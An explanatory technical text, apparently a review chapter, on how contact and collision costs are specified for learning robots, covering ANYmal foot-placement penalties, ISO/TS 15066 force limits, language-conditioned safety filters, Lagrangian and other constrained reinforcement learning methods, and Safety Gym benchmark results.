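Stolle, Arm and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance*, penalised both touch and force. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to place its right front foot at a given point while it stood or walked on the other three legs. A robot that can do this can push a button or open a door without an arm. At each step it earned:

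tracking reward = 14 × exp(−distance from foot to target / 0.8)

With distances in metres, the reward is 14 points when the foot is on the target and about 7.5 when it is half a metre away.

Stolle and colleagues first trained the robot to reach without obstacles, because learning to avoid them at the same time slowed training. They then added boxes weighing 10 to 30 kilograms and gradually raised the new contact penalties from zero. The boxes could move, which slowed the simulation but gave the robot experience of pushing things. The robot sensed the boxes through a grid of height measurements around its body, spaced 10 centimetres apart.

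The penalties at full weight were:

| Body part | For each step in contact | For each newton of force |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching foot | −80 | −40 |
| Other feet | −20 | −0.2 |
| Hips and knees | −40 | −0.2 |

A contact counted if its force exceeded 0.001 newtons, a threshold meant to screen out numerical errors. The other three feet could touch the ground without penalty, but not obstacles.

Stolle and colleagues reasoned that a touch penalty alone would allow a short, hard push, while a force penalty alone would allow a slow push with minimal force. They did not measure either exploit, and they report no robot trained with only one penalty.

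The example with the box supports their first prediction and complicates the second. A force penalty is small for very light contact, so a robot could nudge something that moves easily. But when friction is substantial, a penalty on summed force is lower for the shove than for the gentle push, and adding a touch penalty widens the difference. With the weights for the reaching foot, the total penalty would be 192,000 points for the gentle push and 36,400 for the shove. Neither would be worthwhile, because the robot could earn at most 4,200 points from tracking in the six seconds it had per target, assuming 50 steps per second. The weights would therefore deter any substantial push without teaching the robot to push gently.

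If Stolle and colleagues had penalised only the reaching foot, the robot could have moved a box with its hip. They therefore also applied the force and touch penalties to the hips, knees and other feet, with lower weights and a different balance between the two. For the reaching foot, the force penalty outweighs the touch penalty above 2 newtons, but for a hip it does so only above 200 newtons. The hip penalty therefore works much like a touch penalty, and like one it does too little to discourage short, hard pushes.

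The penalty for the 180-newton shove would be only 380 points if the robot used its hip. If the shove let the foot reach a target that had been half a metre out of reach, the robot would gain about 6.5 points per step and make up the penalty in a little over a second. A trained robot might still not shove the box, because walking round it might earn nearly as much. Stolle and colleagues report no such shoves.

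The robot's trunk had no obstacle penalties of its own. Instead, the robot lost 2 points for each step in which trunk contact exceeded 0.1 newtons. A force above 1 newton ended the episode with a loss of 500 points, a rule meant mainly to catch falls. In a simulated test with four obstacles close together, the back of the trunk bumped lightly into obstacles. The small penalty for light contact may have contributed, but the robot also had too little room to turn.

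### Permitting contact on command

A robot that never touches anything with its foot cannot open a door. Stolle and colleagues therefore gave the policy an extra input, a switch that permits contact. When the switch was on, the program removed the obstacle penalties for the reaching foot but kept those for the rest of the body. The program set the switch at random in each training episode, so the same policy learned both to avoid obstacles with that foot and to touch them.

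In a test on the real robot, the researchers placed a target for the foot inside an obstacle. When they forbade contact, the foot stayed clear of the obstacle and therefore far from the target. When they switched to allowing contact, the foot moved to within 7.3 centimetres of the target and tipped the obstacle over on the way.

Forbidding contact slightly reduced accuracy even when there was nothing to avoid. Over 1,024 random targets in open space, the average distance between foot and target was 0.047 metres with contact permitted and 0.057 metres with contact forbidden. An extra centimetre matters little for pushing a door, but it could make the robot miss a small button.

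In another simulated test, the target was around the corner of an obstacle. An earlier policy from the same research group, which had trained without obstacles and could not sense them, moved the foot straight toward the target. The foot hit the corner and the robot fell. The new policy took a longer route and reached the target without a collision. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the new policy also had the height measurements and had trained around boxes.

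The avoidance also worked on the real robot. The robot moved its foot around a cardboard box in five repeated trials and around a metal bin, a shape that was not in its training.

### Force and pressure limits for people

A shove that does no harm to a box may injure a person. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually known as ISO/TS 15066, sets safety requirements for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One method it allows is *power and force limiting*, in which a robot may touch a worker if the contact stays below the limits set for the body part it hits.

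The limits cover both force and pressure, which is force divided by contact area. A 50-newton force produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 5 square centimetres, but 100 newtons per square centimetre when applied to half a square centimetre. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces.

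The specification also distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps part of the body against something, so the person cannot pull away. In *transient* contact, the robot strikes the person, who can move back. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that the force limits for a brief impact are twice those for clamping. The impact limit for the upper arm is 300 newtons, which implies 150 newtons for clamping. For the thigh, the limits are 440 and 220 newtons.

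Han and colleagues tested the limits for brief impacts by swinging a 13-kilogram pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They increased the speed until each man reported pain, using either a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres or a wedge with a 5-millimetre edge radius. The table gives the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, and the last row comes from an earlier experiment, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, as Han and colleagues report it:

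| Limit or test | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066, brief impact | 300 N | 440 N |
| Cylinder | 272 N | 311 N |
| Wedge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Circle 30 mm across, with the body part strapped in place | 115 N | 204 N |

The specification is meant to keep contact below the onset of pain, but its limits are above even these 75th percentiles, the forces at which three quarters of the volunteers had felt pain. Pain does not always mean injury, and the researchers saw reddened skin in only two cases and no bruises. All the volunteers were young men, so the results may not apply to children or older people.

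The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder, which suggests that force alone is an incomplete measure. A simulator that replaces a gripper with spheres and boxes may estimate the total force reasonably well but get the contact area, and therefore the pressure, badly wrong. A designer turning the specification into a training cost would also need the simulator to identify which part of the body is touched and whether the person can move away.

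### Why displacement is a poor measure of harm to people

A displacement penalty like the one Ni and colleagues used would miss some of the most dangerous contacts. If a gripper presses a worker's hand against a table, the hand's displacement is close to zero however hard the gripper presses. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots.

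Pain research shows directly that contact can hurt people without moving them. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 40 men, with a support behind each body part to keep it from sliding back. They recorded the force at which pressure became painful and the force at which the men could no longer bear it. A displacement penalty would have been almost zero at both forces.

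The measure can also penalize the robot when it has done no harm. Someone who feels a light touch on the arm may step back half a metre unhurt, and the robot would receive a large penalty. It would also receive a penalty when people walk around on their own.

A displacement penalty can even rank two contacts of equal force in the wrong order. A person who can move back travels further than one who is pinned against a wall, so the penalty is larger for the person who can move. That contact is less dangerous, and ISO/TS 15066 permits twice as much force for it.

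### Where the standard stands now

ISO still publishes ISO/TS 15066, which it last confirmed in 2022 and now lists as due for revision. But most of the specification's requirements have moved into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in February 2025. That month, ISO also abandoned a plan to turn the specification into a separate full standard, according to its project record for *Robotics – Collaborative applications* (2025).

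The second part of the revised standard, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), includes two methods that resemble measures of contact cost. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot a safe distance from people, much like a proximity measure, and power and force limiting restricts how hard it can press or strike. The rules for separation distance are in a mandatory annex, while the numerical contact limits are in an informative one.

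The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of the revised standard legal weight in the EU from 7 September 2026. Machinery that follows them is now presumed to meet the Machinery Directive requirements that they cover. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the Commission's list of standards under the directive lapses the same day.

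The revision also created a class of weak robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the limits for this class as 10 kilograms of moving parts, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. In the pain study that the standard relies on, 50 newtons was below the pain threshold at every body site the researchers tested. The machine must be physically unable to exceed these limits, even without its safety software, so this protection does not depend on what a policy has learned.

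None of this directly covers a robot that tidies a home, or the simulated kitchens in which Fan and colleagues applied their 200-newton limit. BSI says the standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

### Which objects count

All four measures also need a list of the objects they apply to. The switch on the ANYmal robot lets the foot touch either everything or nothing, but a person might want a robot to push a book aside and leave a wine bottle alone. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the user names the forbidden objects in a written instruction, such as "avoid the milk box".

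Giving such an instruction directly to a VLA model may not work. Tabbara and colleagues found that written safety constraints could have little effect on the movements a model produced, and they suggest that a model may ignore such wording if it was absent from training. They therefore trained a separate *safety filter*, a program that checks each proposed movement and substitutes another if it predicts a violation. During training, the filter used this distance measure:

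safety margin = shortest distance between the robot and any named object − minimum allowed distance

The robot includes its whole arm and anything it is holding. A negative margin counts as a collision. For each situation, the filter learns to estimate the lowest future margin if the robot acts as safely as it can, with events further in the future counting for less. Unlike a sum of penalties over an episode, this estimate does not let a long safe stretch make up for one collision.

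To test whether the filter followed the instruction, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in a simulated scene, named only one of them, and steered the arm toward each in separate runs. When picking up and placing a block, the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unmentioned one in 74%. When wiping a surface, the figures were 38% and 56%. The filter did not avoid everything in the scene, but it often let the arm hit the named object and sometimes kept the arm away from the object it was free to touch.

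The filter also made the robot fail at its task more often. In a broader test of the block task over 50 scenes, the robot always succeeded without the filter but hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes. With the filter, which saw the scene through cameras, collisions fell to 46% and success fell to 40%. When the researchers gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, collisions stayed at 46% and success rose to 60%. Poor vision therefore explains some of the lost success, but not the remaining collisions.

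New objects made the instruction less effective. The researchers replaced the familiar objects with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training. In the block task, the robot touched the named object in 52% of runs and the unmentioned one in 60%. This difference of eight percentage points is little evidence that the filter was protecting the named object in particular.

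Distance is also too narrow a measure for some instructions. A robot can spill a drink or unbalance a stack without coming close to a forbidden object. Tabbara and colleagues considered using vision-language models, which interpret images and text, to detect such failures. They tested eleven on 250 images in which a named object had been disturbed and 250 in which none had. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe scenes. Another caught 85.6% of the failures but misclassified 64.4% of the safe scenes as failures. The researchers concluded that the models were too unreliable to define failure for the filter, so they kept the distance measure.

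Even a filter that followed every instruction perfectly would protect only the objects someone had named, so "avoid the wine bottle" would leave the lamp beside it unprotected. It would be safer to treat everything except the target as off limits by default, as the rule for the pot in *Prism-GRPO* does, and use language to grant exceptions, such as "you may move the book". If someone forgot an exception, the robot would usually be slower or fail to finish, rather than risk breaking the lamp.

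## How does constrained reinforcement learning differ from a penalty?

With a penalty, the designer subtracts a measure of contact from the reward and chooses how many points to deduct for each contact. The amount of contact that results depends on training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps the measure separate from the reward and sets a limit on its total. The training program then has to find the weight on contact that keeps the policy within that limit.

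Training under a limit is called constrained reinforcement learning. Its standard mathematical description is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit *d*. The problem is then:

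maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost per episode ≤ *d*

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for robots that learn by trial and error. In their experiments, the cost was 1 for any step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable, however high its return. Policies within the limit are compared only by return, so reducing contact further is not rewarded.

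### Choosing a limit and choosing a weight

Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot check before training whether a penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how narrow the usable range can be. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and gave it a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. The zone had no walls, so the cost did not measure contact. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred an enormous cost, while with a weight of 5 it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

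In the chair example too, the right penalty weight depended on the length of the detour, whereas a limit of one contact step in every two episodes means the same thing in any room.

Finding the right penalty weight by trial and error takes a full training run per attempt. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from outside robotics, where at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. A systematic search took seven training runs to find a penalty that met the target without overshooting it by much. They also argue that a limit makes a relaxed requirement easier to spot. Raising a limit from 25 to 50 is clearly a relaxation, whereas lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

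Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that a penalty may work better for a mild preference, such as smoother movement. Someone also has to choose a limit, such as 25 contact steps, and people don't usually think about broken crockery in those units.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training program adjust the weight. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The derivation starts by combining the return and the excess cost in one number:

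*L* = expected return − λ × (expected cost − *d*)

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ, zero or above, that makes *L* smallest. If the policy's cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower *L* without bound by raising λ. If the cost is under the limit, the bracket is negative, and the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves *L* equal to the expected return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit, which solves the original problem.

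Training approximates this contest by alternating between two steps. In one, the program holds λ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using a new reward:

reward at each step − λ × cost at each step

The remaining part of *L*, λ × *d*, is the same for every policy, so the program can ignore it. In the other step, the program holds the policy fixed and adjusts λ. As *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows, the slope of *L* with respect to λ is −(expected cost − *d*). The opponent wants *L* to fall, so λ has to move the opposite way:

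new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − *d*))

The maximum stops the multiplier from going below zero, where it would reward contact.

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 65. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. If it was 0.2 before, the robot now loses 0.6 points for each unsafe step instead of 0.2. If the next batch averages 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1. If the step size were zero, the multiplier would never change, and the method would be an ordinary fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

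### The chair under a limit

Suppose the designer allows the robot an average of 0.5 contact steps per episode. Driving round the chair returns 6.6 with no contact, ramming it returns 7.5 with two contact steps, and dragging it returns 7.6 with eight. A robot that always drives round meets the limit but leaves the allowance unused. Ramming adds 0.9 to the return for two contact steps, or 0.45 per step, while dragging adds only 0.125 per step. The best policy therefore spends the whole allowance on ramming. It rams the chair in a quarter of episodes and drives round it in the rest:

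expected return = 0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 6.6 = 6.825

The matching multiplier is 0.45, the break-even penalty. At that weight ramming is worth 7.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 6.6, the same as the detour, and dragging is worth only 4.0. Adding back λ × *d*, which is 0.225, gives 6.825 again. The values match because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves, solving the constrained problem and choosing the best multiplier lead to the same return for a broad class of policies. The result holds approximately for sufficiently flexible neural networks. At the optimum, then, the Lagrangian method amounts to a well-chosen penalty, and its advantage is that it provides a way to find the weight.

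The equivalence has exceptions. A designer who doesn't know how heavy the chair is might want the limit to hold for every plausible weight. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with this kind of uncertainty about the physics, where even the best multiplier does not reproduce the constrained solution.

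In the simple case, a weight of 0.45 also fails to steer training toward ramming the chair one quarter of the time, because always ramming, always driving round it and every mixture of the two are worth 6.6. At 0.44 the robot does best by ramming every time, which is four times the permitted contact, and at 0.46 it does best by never touching the chair.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in a patrol task. A robot had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. The best policy chooses between the available moves at random, with equal probability. No fixed set of weights makes this policy score higher than all others. Depending on the weights, the robot neglects the regions, stays in one of them permanently, or scores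 equally well under every policy. The best policy in a constrained problem often involves chance, and Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a way to compute such policies when the problem is small enough to write out in full.

In the chair example, suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.01, and training finds the best policy after every update. The robot drags the chair in the first batch of episodes, then switches to ramming, and the multiplier reaches 0.45 after 26 updates. After that, each batch of ramming raises it by 0.015 and each batch of detours lowers it by 0.005, so training settles into a cycle of one batch of ramming to three of detours. Contact averages exactly 0.5 steps per episode over the cycle, but no single policy in the cycle has that average. If the designer stops training when the current policy is the ramming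 one, the finished robot rams the chair every time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deal with this by giving the policy the multiplier as an extra input and updating the multiplier while the robot works. Their proof shows that the constraint is met on average over the long run. In a household robot built this way, the multiplier would in effect record past contact, and the robot would ram a chair once enough trips without contact had lowered the multiplier.

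Even a policy that mixes correctly hits the chair hard in one episode out of four, and the limit permits this because it applies to the average across all episodes and rooms. If half of the episodes took place in a room with a 60-step detour, ramming there would gain 1.75 points per contact step. The best policy would use its whole allowance in that room, ramming the chair in half of the episodes there and in none elsewhere. This uses contact efficiently, but the people who live with that chair bear all of the ramming. The robot also prefers ramming to dragging, as before, because adding a limit does not correct a poor measure of contact.

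### Why the multiplier oscillates

In practice, changing a policy takes many updates, and this delay makes the swings larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the patrol policy gradually, and after about 382,000 short runs one multiplier passed the level at which the policy should have switched. The policy did not switch until about 390,000 runs, when the multiplier was already well past that level.

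*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to explain why the cost and the multiplier oscillate. The standard update adds up past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. The multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, when more pressure is no longer needed. The excess weight then pushes the cost far below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises again. In the paper's plots, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

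Their remedy adds two terms to the running total:

multiplier = sum of past violations + current violation + rate at which the cost is rising

Each term has its own weight, and the multiplier cannot go below zero. Suppose the weight on the current violation is 0.02 and the limit is 25. This term adds 0.8 to the multiplier at a cost of 65 and 0.4 at a cost of 45, so its contribution shrinks while the cost is still above the limit. The last term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing quickly, even if it hasn't reached the limit. This method is called PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control and is used in many kinds of machinery. On a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 200, it damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations.

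A smaller step size also reduces the swings, but then the multiplier may respond too late. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, warns that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows training. Achiam and colleagues saw a late response with their four-legged robot, whose cost stayed close to the limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training, and then spiked because the multiplier increased too slowly. A robot learning to avoid contact could have the same problem. While it can barely move, it hits nothing, so the multiplier stays near zero, and contact carries almost no penalty when the robot learns to drive.

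Starting with a high multiplier does not solve this well. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on a simpler robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a new update rule, a controller that includes the standard and PID updates as special cases. It oscillates less, but the paper tested it only in simulation.

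### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method can satisfy the limit at the end of training after breaking it many times along the way, which matters when a robot learns in a real kitchen. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the limit.

CPO makes each update within a *trust region*, a set of policies that behave much like the current one. From the latest batch of episodes, CPO estimates how the return and the cost would change for policies in this region. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. Solving this problem also produces a multiplier. CPO computes a new multiplier for every update, so past violations do not accumulate in it. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces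 the cost.

The estimates can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the new policy can overshoot:

expected cost after the update ≤ *d* + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any situation. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is 140. But if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so with these values every policy satisfies the bound. It is useful only for much smaller updates, which would slow training.

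In practice CPO did far better than the bound. In the simpler tests it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the standard multiplier update often overshot or overcorrected. In most tests, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding a term to the cost for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, were surprised to find that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym.

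### P3O, a penalty on the excess

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, went back to a fixed weight but applied it only to cost above the limit. Leaving out the details of how their algorithm, P3O, estimates each part, it maximises:

expected return − κ × max(0, expected cost − *d*)

With the chair, a limit of 0.5 and κ = 1, ramming every time scores 7.5 − 1.5 = 6.0 and driving around it every time scores 6.6. Ramming in a quarter of episodes scores 6.825, because the average contact is within the limit and incurs no penalty. This objective therefore singles out the best mixture, which no fixed penalty per contact step can do.

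The weight κ has to be large enough. At 0.3, ramming every time would have the highest score, 7.05. Zhang and colleagues prove that κ need only be as large as the multiplier at the optimum, but a designer does not know that value in advance. Making κ enormous causes another problem, because the program estimates the cost from the current policy's episodes and the possible error grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues found that one value of κ worked well across their tasks when they rescaled the estimates to a standard range. That makes κ easier to set than an ordinary penalty weight, since any value in a wide range leads to much the same policy.

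P3O also extends easily to several limits. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* to train a controller for a six-jointed arm that works near people. They set separate limits on body collisions, obstacles coming too close to the tool, gripper speed and joint speed. With an ordinary penalty, they would have had to tune four weights against one another. As with the ANYmal robot, a switch lifts the limit on the tool when the task requires it to touch something.

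### Stricter limits

All the methods so far restrict the average. Ray and colleagues mention several stricter kinds of limit, and the chair shows how much they differ:

| Limit | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.5 contact steps per episode | Ram in 25% of episodes | 6.825 |
| Contact in at most 5% of episodes | Drag in 5% of episodes | 6.65 |
| Average of 0.5 contact steps in the worst 10% of episodes | Ram in 2.5% of episodes | 6.62 |
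| No contact in any episode | Always drive round | 6.6 |

The second row is a *chance constraint*, which limits how often something bad happens but not how bad it is. Under this constraint, dragging the chair for eight steps counts the same as touching it briefly. The third row limits the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst episodes. CVaR accounts for severity but is harder to estimate, because only one episode in ten counts toward it. Lee and colleagues considered CVaR for their arm but decided against it because they would have needed a network that predicts the full distribution of outcomes and would have had to tune the risk settings.

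*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the limit to each episode. The policy receives the remaining allowance as an input, and once the allowance is gone, a large loss replaces the normal reward at every step. A robot can then learn to be more careful as its allowance runs down. In theory the loss should be infinite, so a finite one enforces the limit only approximately.

Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the chair, brushing against it for one step and arriving after 31 steps with a return of 6.9. If the limit is an average of one contact step per episode, the best policy rams the chair in half of all episodes and takes the detour in the rest, for an average return of 7.05. If the limit is at most one contact step in every episode, ramming is not allowed, and the robot brushes past every time. Many people would prefer that to ramming the chair half the time.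 No ordinary penalty would produce this behavior, because brushing past beats the detour only if the penalty is below 0.3 and beats ramming only if the penalty is above 0.6.

A limit on every episode is achievable only if some policy can meet it with certainty. When a person might step in front of the robot, or a chair might be just out of view, the only such policy may be to stay still.

A designer can also set a limit for every situation. A limit of 0.05 would forbid the robot from choosing its actions in a way that carried more than a 5% chance of contact at any step. Each situation then needs its own multiplier, so a neural network has to supply them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks make the oscillation worse and can penalise safe places merely because they are close to dangerous ones. It proposes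 a more stable way to train them.

A limit on the current step's cost can take effect too late to prevent a collision. A robot that is 20 centimetres from a chair, needs 30 to stop and has no room to turn will hit the chair, but its cost is still zero because it has not touched anything yet. *Reachability* methods check whether the robot can still avoid a violation. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses this idea to train VLA models. Like the filter that Tabbara and colleagues built for named objects, the method estimates the lowest future safety margin if the robot acts as safely as it can. If this value is negative, no policy can prevent a violation. Computing it requires a safety margin for every situation the robot meets in training, which is hard to get from camera images, and a network that learns to predict the lowest future margin. Because that network makes mistakes, Tayal and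 Nambi report how safe their policies were in tests and do not claim a guarantee.

### Does a limit only move the problem?

All of these methods take the cost as given. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer who cannot write a reward that covers everything cannot write such a cost either, so the mistakes move from the reward to the cost and the robot is no safer. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards, so nobody has to write them all by hand. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the robot is building.

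A constraint limits only what its cost measures. If the cost counts only the robot's own contact, and the robot rams a chair that knocks over a lamp, the lamp adds nothing to the cost, and no multiplier can correct that. A penalty based on the same measure would also miss the lamp, so this is no reason to prefer a penalty. With a constraint, the designer can at least set a limit on the contacts that the cost does record and check whether the robot stays within it.

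The claim about transfer is a conjecture that Ray and colleagues support with reasoning but no experiment. It is most convincing for their example, because hardly any task calls for hitting a person. It is weaker for objects, since what counts as a collision depends on the task. Even with people, a robot that hands someone a cup or helps them out of a chair has to make contact, so it needs a rule closer to the force limits of ISO/TS 15066.

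A general rule also needs a detector that works wherever the rule applies. Tabbara and colleagues' filter used the same instructions for unfamiliar objects, but it lost most of its protective effect.

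## What did Safety Gym and its successors find?

A limit on contact is useful only if training can find a policy that stays within it and still completes the task. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well algorithms find such policies. Ray and colleagues described its design and first results.

### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Safety Gym has three robots. *Point* moves across a flat floor, with one control for turning and one for driving forward or back. *Car* has two wheels, each with its own motor, and has to coordinate them even to drive straight. *Doggo* walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee.

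Safety Gym also has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives or walks to a marked area, and a new one then appears somewhere else. In Button, it has to press whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it has to move a box to a marked area. The robot earns reward for progress as well as for finishing.

Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is for checking whether a robot can learn the task. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments, and level 2 is much more crowded than level 1. The program rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route as Hao's arms did with the two pillars. The robot senses objects through simulated lidar, with a separate reading for each kind, so it can tell a vase from a pillar before it touches either.

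Five kinds of object can add to the cost:

| Object | Description | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical body | Entering the circle |
| Vase | A small block that moves when pushed | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A large fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Any button that is not highlighted | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around by itself | Touching it |

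Any step with one or more of these events adds 1 to the cost.

Only some Safety Gym tasks assign a cost to contact, although OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, explains unsafe behaviour as running into clutter. In six of the 18 environments (level 1 of Goal and Push, with three robots each), the only cost is for entering hazards, which are areas with nothing to hit. Goal also includes one vase at this level, and Push one pillar, but hitting either has no cost, so these environments do not test whether a robot avoids contact. The other 12 combine hazards with objects that the robot can hit, and add the costs for both into a single total.

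Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for researchers who lack the computing power to run all 18. Four of those six count only hazards as safety violations, so a researcher who used the smaller set could report large safety improvements that had little to do with collisions.

### The 2019 results

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in every environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored the cost. The others were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds on TRPO, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

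They reported results relative to PPO. The return is a percentage of PPO's return, and the excess cost is:

excess cost = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25)

If PPO averaged 65 unsafe steps per episode and another algorithm averaged 35, the second would have an excess cost of 10/40, or 25%. An algorithm below the limit gets zero however far below it is, so extra caution in one environment cannot make up for violations in another. The first two columns of figures are averages over all 18 environments, and the rest show the return for each robot:

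| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 144% | 116% | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 35% | 37% | 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 101% | 79% | 55% |

PPO and TRPO earned high returns by going straight through whatever was in the way, since the cost had no effect on their training. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but also lost most of the return. Over all of training, including the early mistakes, they took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO.

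CPO kept much more of the return because it often failed to meet the limit. With Doggo, its excess cost was 107%, worse than PPO's. Ray and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the approximations CPO uses for each update. They also tested CPO without the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added in most of their original tests, so it was not quite the method that had done well in 2017.

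Any policy within the limit ranks above every policy that exceeds it, so a robot that never moves, and therefore never enters a hazard, ranks above the Doggo robot trained with CPO. A good safety score alone is little evidence that a robot is useful.

### Careful robots and idle ones

The problem is clearest with Doggo. It learned to walk to its goals when trained with PPO, so its body was not too hard to control. The Lagrangian methods worked at least in part on Point and Car when limits applied. But when Doggo had to learn to walk and to stay within the limit at the same time, it learned to do almost nothing.

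Doggo may have failed for the same reason as the kitchen robots that picked up an object and stopped. Ray and colleagues do not show this, but it would explain why the failure was so much worse with Doggo, the robot that took longest to learn to move.

The constrained robots also accomplished less in more crowded rooms. At level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 35% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51%. At level 2, they earned 13% and 15%. Some loss is unavoidable, since going around obstacles takes longer than going through them and the robot has only 1,000 steps.

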